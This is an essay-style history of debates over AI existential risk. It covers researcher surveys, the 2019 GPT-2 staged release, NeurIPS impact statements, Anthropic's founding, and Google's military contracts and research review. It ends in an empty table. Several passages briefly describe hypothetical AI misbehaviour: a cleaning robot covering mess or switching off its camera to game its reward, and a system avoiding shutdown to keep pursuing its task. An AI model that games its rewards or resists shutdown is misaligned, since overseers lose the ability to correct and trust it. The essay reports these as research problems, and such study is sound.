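AI Impacts, a research group that also conducts surveys, summarized the poll in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous form to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of achievement. The form quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, roughly an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in almost every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied, choosing from four answers. None chose "in the next 10 years",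 six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows saw no danger that required planning.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but reported the answers as if he had asked whether it was a threat. Russell had answered the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people worried about AI risk as unworried. Bostrom also thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

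They added that Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, which Etzioni had not. More than half of the respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 29 of the hundred replied and the 15% covered everything from a somewhat worse world to extinction. Etzioni's poll had more respondents than this group and a higher response rate.

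Dafoe and Russell also read too much into the poll when they suggested its headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. The form had no "don't know" option, so "more than 25 years" was the natural choice for anyone who thought superintelligence might come eventually, whether in 30 years or 1,000.

Etzioni replied on November 2. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He defended the poll as unique data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't explain why a danger more than 25 years away should count as no danger. By 2019 his article had a milder headline, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*. The fellows seem to have been right about the poll's first option, because its ten years ended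 in March 2026 without any machine that met Bostrom's definition.

### What it cost to be worried

Etzioni and Russell were senior enough to argue in magazines, but Krueger was a beginner when he arrived in Montreal in 2013. He says he kept quiet at first, partly to learn to program and partly because he didn't know how people would react. He found that most of the experts hadn't thought about the risk. He had expected them either to have good reasons not to worry or to look forward to AI replacing humanity. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

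Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, thought such fears came from people reading too much science fiction. After the Future of Life Institute published its first open letter on AI in January 2015, Bengio played down the danger on Radio Canada. He posted the interview to the group's mailing list with an article that criticized the letter. Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them by Krueger and 11 by Bengio. Krueger also remembers Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

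Krueger writes that virtually everyone he talked to in those years mocked him, or called him crazy or a fear-monger. The email he reproduces is better evidence than his memories of those conversations, which are about a decade old, because he wrote it at the time. He doesn't describe losing a grant, a job or a place in the group, and he went on to a career in AI research. Bengio answered Krueger, then a master's student, eleven times, and later changed his mind and became a leading advocate for action on the risk. By Delborne's definition, this is ordinary scientific resistance, with some rudeness, rather than suppression.

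But Krueger is one of the people who stayed. A student put off by the mockery could have picked another topic without anyone knowing. A master's student also needs his supervisor's recommendation to go further, so it took some nerve to contradict Bengio in front of the group.

### Recasting the danger as engineering

The open letter that Krueger and Bengio argued about came out of a private conference in Puerto Rico that January. The Future of Life Institute had invited academics, company researchers and people worried about existential risk. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and an attached document listed priorities in law, economics and computer science, including how to verify that a system meets its specification. People could sign the letter without believing in an intelligence explosion. Musk gave $10 million for this kind of research.

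In his email to the group, Krueger complained that the priorities document lacked urgency, and guessed that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He also pointed out that it had darker passages. According to one, a system choosing the best actions for a task would naturally avoid anything that kept it from continuing, which could be a problem when people wanted to shut it down. Bostrom had made much the same argument, but the document presented it as an open technical problem and cited possible solutions.

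*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) took this approach further. Dario Amodei, who later became the head of Anthropic, and Chris Olah wrote it while at Google, with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They discussed accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended, and illustrated them with an office cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. If the robot's objective mentions only dirt, it might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (negative side effects). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its own camera (reward hacking). People can't check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback which items are rubbish and which belong to somebody (scalable oversight). It should be able to experiment with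 mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

For each problem, Amodei and his colleagues suggested experiments that researchers could run on existing systems. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. A student could now study reward hacking and submit the results to a conference without mentioning extinction. The problems are real in small systems, so a sceptic like Etzioni also had reason to want them solved.

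Some authors, however, left out part of what they thought. Two of the *Concrete Problems* group, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. In a later series of posts on "pragmatic AI safety", Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was written for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then discussed many of the same research areas, this time giving existential risk as the reason to work on them.

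Few researchers have admitted to self-censorship so openly, though this was a mild case. Nobody ordered the omission, and it affected the stated reasons for the research, not its findings. Hendrycks was also describing how he expected readers to react, which is weaker evidence about the field than an actual rejection. Still, anyone who judged opinion in the field by what its papers said about extinction would have underestimated how many authors were worried. The omission also kept sceptical reviewers from challenging the belief behind the work.

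### Surveys of what researchers believe

If some worried researchers softened their papers, others may have said nothing, and perhaps a silent majority agreed with Bostrom. Anonymous surveys are a reasonable way to find out how many researchers were worried, but they are less useful for finding out whether those researchers kept quiet.

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to assume machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three rounds.

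| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

Individual answers varied widely. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, but 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Just over half said Russell's problem, that a machine does what people ask for rather than what they want, was very important or among the most important in the field. Yet they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. 55% thought people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

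They also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. In 2023, most of these researchers thought a catastrophe was possible and wanted more safety research, but most did not expect one or want progress to slow.

The median was already 5% in 2016, which is odd because Krueger says almost everyone mocked him in the years shortly before. Respondents may have been franker on an anonymous form, or they may have written down a number without thinking much about it. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which fits Krueger's impression that his colleagues hadn't considered the matter.

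### Objections to the surveys

In 2023, AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 people to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had been on the 2009 panel. He read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions took the doomers' perspective, and that some required respondents to assume the existence of a machine that may never be built. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully.

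His point about the assumption is fair but matters less than one might expect, because AI Impacts also asked about extinction without assuming such a machine. One version of the question began, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", and also covered a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

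Wording affects forecasts of dates much more. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance that they could do every job until 2116, though the two questions ask nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are evidence against the accuracy of their forecasts. They also cite a study in which the public's estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Someone who writes "5%" may mean only that the risk is small but worth mentioning.

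Another objection is that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for work on existential risk, funded the survey. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' research, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. The funders are more likely to have influenced the choice of questions than the answers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because he thought vague questions about extinction drew attention from more urgent problems. The 2023 survey did ask about such problems, and 86% of those asked about false information thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

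The low response rate is the survey's most serious weakness. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists another possible bias, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

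Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the topic in the invitation, and found that most groups replied at similar rates and that seniority hardly affected the answers on extreme harm. But the views of the 85% who didn't respond are still unknown and could change the result a lot. If all of them put the risk below 10%, which is very unlikely, the share of researchers who put it at 10% or more would fall from between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, to between 6% and 8%. The AI Impacts respondents don't look like the audience at the Harvard event in the 2026 study, who had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk and whose average estimate beforehand was 50.5%.

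Other surveys have mostly found less worry. A 2019 survey asked 2,652 machine learning researchers about the same five outcomes. Of these, 524 replied, and the median probability given to "extremely bad" was 2%. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. Both results appear in Grace and colleagues' paper.

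### More recent answers

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reported that 1,489 people answered a question on the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe loss of power, with a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18%. About a tenth of those invited took part. The mean had hardly risen since 2023, and the median had either doubled from 5% or stayed at 10%, depending on which wording of the 2023 question is used for comparison.

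*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more alarming numbers. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if people carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone, so these figures aren't comparable to estimates of extinction risk.

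Opinion on slowing AI development may have changed more. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In a 2023 survey, only 35% preferred a slower pace, though that survey asked what would make respondents optimistic rather than what they wanted done.

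Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed people at AI companies on film in 2026 and published twelve of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. SMARTmania noted that Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders hold these views and will state them under their own names, but not how common the views are.

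### Whether the worried kept quiet

A 2022 survey of language researchers came closest to testing whether people misjudge opinion in their own field. The organizers wanted to reach 6,323 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, and 327 took part. A large minority of them, 36%, agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and were badly wrong on several subjects. For example, they greatly overestimated how many believed that larger models would solve the field's practical problems.

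Interviews suggest that many researchers had no settled opinion to hide. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI, most of them chosen from authors at two leading conferences. Months later, about half said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A single conversation should be less likely to change the beliefs of people who have been quietly afraid for years, although Gates may also have persuaded some interviewees by raising the subject.

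Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it at practically zero. Severin Field began from this gap in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what drives such differences. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that machines with very different goals would all try to protect themselves and gather resources. The least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain the ideas better, but people may also read about the subject because they already find it worrying.

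## Company safety promises and the dispute over GPT-2, 2014 to 2021

Some of the people who took Bostrom's argument seriously were trying to build the machines he wrote about. DeepMind and OpenAI both hired researchers who worried about existential risk, and both promised to handle the technology more carefully than an ordinary company would. That promise gave researchers who thought advanced AI could be catastrophic a fairly good reason to help build it. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the leading labs' belief in the special dangers of AI was more than marketing, but also made it easy for them to tell compelling stories about themselves.

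### DeepMind's ethics board

Shane Legg, one of the three founders of the London AI company DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. According to a 2019 article in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, a contract gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind might create. AGI roughly means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

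Google did not publish the board's membership. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes an early meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk left thinking the board was worthless. Musk was not neutral, since he helped found a rival lab the same year as the meeting. But because Google kept the board secret, outsiders could not tell whether it ever reviewed anything.

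DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had suggested, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google had ended the talks that spring. A board made up mostly of Google executives was to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

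Google had a financial interest in refusing DeepMind independence, because DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and Google would have been paying for research it no longer controlled. There is no public sign that Google stopped the founders from raising any particular concern, but they didn't get the power to overrule Google in a serious disagreement, which was the main reason to want independence.

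### OpenAI's founding aims and charter

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, co-chaired by Musk and the investor Sam Altman. It promised to benefit humanity without having to make money for anyone, and it encouraged its researchers to publish. Musk told an interviewer that the best defense against AI misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have superhuman powers.

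OpenAI's founders promised openness partly to recruit scientists who wanted to publish, and in private they were less attached to it. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI released in 2024 during a dispute with Musk, its research director Ilya Sutskever wrote that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy until then "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

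In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity, and that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help. It also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. According to Toby Shevlane's 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, no other prominent lab was saying this publicly at the time. But OpenAI also committed in the charter to staying at the cutting edge, reasoning that a lab with weak models would have little influence. Employees who wanted to slow down and managers who wanted bigger models could therefore both cite the charter in support.

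### The debate inside OpenAI

Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 and gave many of them pseudonyms. He had interests of his own, since a fund that supports work on long-term risks paid for part of his research, and he joined DeepMind in April 2022, after finishing his draft but before making some final additions. His account of the discussions inside OpenAI relies heavily on two employees, whom he calls Cameron and Robin. Both had reason to present the decision favorably, though Cameron in particular admitted to motives that a press office would probably have left out.

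GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 117 million in its predecessor. When given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story and added a plausible biologist from the University of La Paz. It often took several tries to produce anything this good.

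Staff had been playing with the model during 2018, and some found it alarming. Cameron remembers colleagues telling him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, he used it at an airport to generate fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He shared the results with colleagues, who became more worried.

OpenAI also wanted to use GPT-2 to try out some ideas about publishing research. In early 2018, some of its staff had joined academics from Oxford and Cambridge in writing a report on the malicious use of AI, which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings. Cameron and Robin both told Shevlane that the GPT-2 decision was partly symbolic. Cameron thought that if researchers didn't start changing their publishing habits while it still looked like a joke, they wouldn't be ready when it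 mattered.

OpenAI moved faster because of competition. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned that a related model might one day generate realistic long articles. Cameron expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and he wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

### What OpenAI withheld, and for how long

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it began describing the plan as a "staged release": it would publish larger versions gradually and watch how people used them.

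| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What other groups did |
|---|---|---|
| February | A paper, the smallest model (117 million parameters) and code for generating text | |
| May | The 345-million model; selected partners could apply to study larger ones | A Seattle team published Grover, a similar model built to write fake news, but held back its largest versions |
| August | The 774-million model | Two students at Brown University released a copy of the full-size model |
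| September | | Salesforce released a slightly larger model, and the Seattle team released the largest Grover |
| November | The full 1.5-billion model | |

Shevlane considers this a partial success. OpenAI delayed malicious people's ability to download a comparable model by about four to seven months. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's timetable, although AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Facebook also quietly held back some models. Cameron attributed Nvidia's decision to fear of bad publicity, but Shevlane could not interview the people who had worked on these projects.

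Other companies had reasons to help people copy GPT-2. Google wanted researchers to use its own computer chips instead of Nvidia's, so it gave free computing time to several groups building similar models. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, said his contact at Google asked him to release the copy quietly, to avoid headlines about Google handing out "dangerous compute".

### Publicity or precaution

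Many academics thought OpenAI was advertising. It had briefed a few journalists before the announcement, and some researchers were angry that reporters could try the model first. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. University researchers already resented that work from large company labs got more attention than similar academic work.

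OpenAI needed attention because it was moving away from a pure nonprofit structure and looking for investors. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an improved GPT-2 in April 2019, and that this softened his doubts about a Microsoft investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. So OpenAI was using much the same technology to warn the public and to attract money.

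The warning could still have been sincere. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly call its model dangerous without also saying that it is new and powerful, and researchers get credit for making such things. Any honest warning from a company would therefore have sounded like a boast. Cameron's wish to frame the debate before Google did supports the critics' suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity, but he said he wanted to publicize a change in how researchers share their work. He also said the staff had expected an awful reaction.

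Like LeCun, some researchers also feared that hype would lead to another collapse in funding. A Cambridge doctoral student told Shevlane that researchers talked about AI risk differently among themselves than they did in public.

### The threat to open science

A more serious objection was that secrecy made the public less safe. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought withholding the model was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no defenses ready when someone with bad intentions built one. His team had applied to study GPT-2 but found OpenAI's terms too restrictive, so it built Grover and adapted it to detect machine-written news. When researchers emailed him, Zellers looked up their names on Google before sending them the largest version.

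His detector was useful, and it shows what OpenAI lost by keeping so many scientists out. In its six-month update, OpenAI named only four outside research groups as partners. In April 2019, one of Cameron's colleagues had warned him that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the release.

But the argument proves less than Zellers thought, because a detector helps only if websites use it and readers care about the result, and it may stop working as models improve. Shevlane asked him why giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would be dangerous if releasing Grover with its detector was safe. Zellers agreed that nobody should hand out machine guns, but said that researchers should be able to take them apart to find better defenses. His reply assumes that studying how a weapon works will show how to defend against it. Robin thought AI researchers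 could help with detection, but that OpenAI needed to ask disinformation experts how people might use such a model to, for example, topple governments in East Africa.

Academics also had a professional interest in access to the newest models, since they build careers by publishing papers on them. Some denied any responsibility for misuse. One professor who also worked at a large technology company told Shevlane that even a pen can be used to stab someone in the eye, so what matters is the kind of society that uses the technology. A more pessimistic Canadian doctoral student said that everything he did was probably going to be harmful, but that someone else would do it if he didn't.

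### The student who changed his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, provided the best test of the argument that copying was inevitable. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used roughly $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. He distrusted OpenAI, which he saw as a big organization hoarding information, and its secrecy had made the project more attractive to him.

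Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, called Leahy and explained how propagandists might use the model. Leahy found Clark sympathetic but still leaned towards releasing it. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligent machines safe. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. He worried that researchers would one day build something much more dangerous, and he wanted them to be used to waiting by then.

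This persuaded Leahy at once, and he kept his model private. He told Shevlane that the usual rule in AI was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem. His copy turned out to be considerably worse than the original, so releasing it might not have mattered much.

Shlegeris's argument was a better defense of the decision than the danger of GPT-2. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms. Cameron admitted that the number of similar models already available had also influenced the decision to release it. Critics could reasonably say OpenAI had exaggerated the threat, but if the purpose was to practice being careful, a harmless model was a good choice. The drawback was that some researchers would be less inclined to believe the next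 warning.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

University researchers soon had to discuss harm in their own papers. In 2018, Brent Hecht and several colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should make authors describe the risks of their work as well as its benefits. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, took up the idea after people on Twitter attacked papers it had accepted in 2019. One described a way to generate a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known AI ethics researcher called it transphobic.

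For 2020 the organizers asked every author to add a "broader impact statement" on how the work might affect society. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists. A bad statement was not a reason to reject a paper, though a good one might help a paper that raised ethical problems get accepted.

About 90% of the papers contained a real statement, and the average length was seven sentences, according to a study by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues that Shevlane cites. He also reprints five statements that he picked at random. One group, which worked on judging distances from photographs, mostly summarized its method and said the work had no ethical implications, but warned that a self-driving car could be in trouble if it overestimated distances. Another group warned that people with bad intentions could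 use its method to find data connected with private characteristics. All five groups discussed benefits or technical strengths, and most gave them more space than the dangers.

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed researchers about the rule that year. Some valued being made to think about the consequences of their work, but others felt unqualified or overworked, and one said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." This complaint has some merit, because many NeurIPS papers describe general methods that engineers might use for almost anything. When researchers published an influential paper in 1986 on backpropagation, the method for adjusting a neural network during training, they could hardly have listed the effects it would have by 2020.

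Another objection was that peer review rewards authors for being bland. An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal said that authors wouldn't risk having a paper rejected over an ethical disagreement with a reviewer, so they stuck to safe subjects such as climate change. Several people also suspected that company lawyers and publicists checked the statements of industry researchers, who were already subject to publication review.

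For example, a paper submitted to ICLR 2022, another large conference, originally stated that the work was relevant to AGI, which might escape human control. A reviewer said that the statement lacked nuance and asked the researchers to discuss the paper's specific implications. They replaced it with a statement that they could foresee no negative social impact. The reviewer's request was reasonable and did not require them to drop the subject, so this was not suppression, but a system meant to encourage discussion of risks had given them a reason to delete one.

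In 2020, NeurIPS sent thirteen papers to ethics review and rejected four of them on ethical grounds. It accepted about 1,900 papers and gave a best paper award to one that described GPT-3. OpenAI had delayed publishing GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, partly because of worries about AGI.

In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects anywhere in the paper. They also recruited 105 ethics reviewers and described the process as mainly educational. They rejected only one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight others after their authors made changes. One of the eight described a way to identify chess players from their moves, a method that might also identify people from their writing. Its authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting for studying this danger.

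Shevlane concludes that the rule had more effect on how researchers wrote about risk than on the risk itself. He allows that it may slowly change how they think, but he did not try to measure this.

### The founding of Anthropic

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Cameron said that OpenAI held the paper back for some months and then tried to avoid attention by publishing "a really big, dull paper". But in June 2020 the company began selling access to the model through an API, which let customers use it without downloading it. The API allowed OpenAI to watch for misuse and cut off anyone who broke its rules, and it was also the company's first commercial product. In July, early users made GPT-3 famous by posting examples of what it could do.

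At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. OpenAI said the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. As Shevlane noted in 2022, the group had not criticized OpenAI publicly, but many onlookers assumed they had left because selling GPT-3 conflicted with safety.

Amodei later rejected this explanation. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that the group had not left over the Microsoft deal or commercialization, and that he had worked on commercializing GPT-3 himself. He said they disagreed about how to develop powerful AI, and that it was more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He had an interest in giving this account, because by then Anthropic was also selling its models. But the account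 is also awkward for someone who wants to be known for caution, which makes it more believable.

Critics who worry about existential risk reply that Amodei's group had done much to create the danger. Hao writes that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. He and several other future founders of Anthropic had also helped write a January 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Tom Brown, another founder, was the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Leahy, who by then studied such models full-time, told Shevlane that OpenAI's decision to scale up was "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever".

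According to Hao, Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should build the largest model quickly but delay its release, so that it would have time to make the model safe before a less careful rival caught up. The critics answer that the group then published its methods, which helped the rivals, and that those rivals might not have tried for years.

There is some evidence for each side. Other companies were already building larger models: Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters by August 2019, and Microsoft one with 17 billion by February 2020. But GPT-3 was ten times the size of Microsoft's model, and Hao reports that Google's leaders hesitated to invest on that scale until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Amodei's group probably did speed up development, though nobody can say by how much. GPT-3's size also made it harder to copy, and Shevlane knew of no freely available equivalent in February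 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it.

Anthropic said repeatedly in its early days that it did not want to contribute to an arms race, according to an Interconnects essay, but by autumn 2024 many people thought it had the strongest publicly available model. The essay questions whether founding another lab is an effective way to make AI safer, since making a popular system somewhat safer does more good than building a perfectly safe one that nobody uses. That argument favors staying at OpenAI, but it also gave Anthropic a reason to compete for customers once its founders had left.

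## Ethics teams at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, 2018 to 2023

In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to a military contract, and their managers gave it up. This is probably the clearest case of a large AI company acting on a concern its own staff raised. Within three years Google had lost both leaders of its AI ethics team in a bitter dispute over a research paper.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

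Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used machine learning to help analysts interpret footage from the military's 1,100 drones, partly to better target bombing strikes on the Islamic State. According to The Intercept (2018), Google won a contract for the work in September 2017 and concealed its role by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Google's involvement became public in March 2018.

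About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", according to the extracts in Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the Maven contract at a company-wide meeting. She was trying to sell cloud services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Executives played Maven down as a $9 million deal, but The Intercept reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Fortune (2018) reported that on June 1 Greene told her staff the contract would end in March 2019, with "no follow-on to Maven".

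Google then published a set of AI principles. Pichai promised that the company would not build weapons, other technology made mainly to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, according to Data Center Dynamics. The staff didn't get everything they wanted, since Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it and the principles still permitted other defense work, as Simonite noted in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). But the company gave up a good deal of expected revenue and publicly limited its own work, which companies rarely do after an internal petition.

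Google removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. In a blog post quoted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". Their view is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the timing very well, because a Pentagon advisory board was already comparing AI to the nuclear weapons of the 1940s when Google made the pledge.

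By then Google's employees also had less power. In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later grew to around a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) compares this protest with the one over Maven and quotes Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven. Laura Nolan said that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that Google had learned from Maven to close many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize.

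Google also had more to lose by refusing. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and when Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered contractors to stop using its products. Google's agreement says its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Fortune that these words don't bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called the deal "shameful".

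### The sensitive-topics review

Google's researchers had to get approval for their papers long before 2020, but reviewers mainly looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, the company began requiring anyone who wanted to work on a "sensitive topic" to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams first. Reuters revealed the policy that December in a report that also ran in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

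The list contained dozens of topics. Several were central to AI ethics research, including bias in Google's own services, the analysis of faces and emotions, and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included China, Iran, Israel, religion, COVID-19, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, home security, location data, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. Google explained on an internal web page that seemingly harmless projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

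Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light.

| Subject of the paper | What the draft contained | What changed |
|---|---|---|
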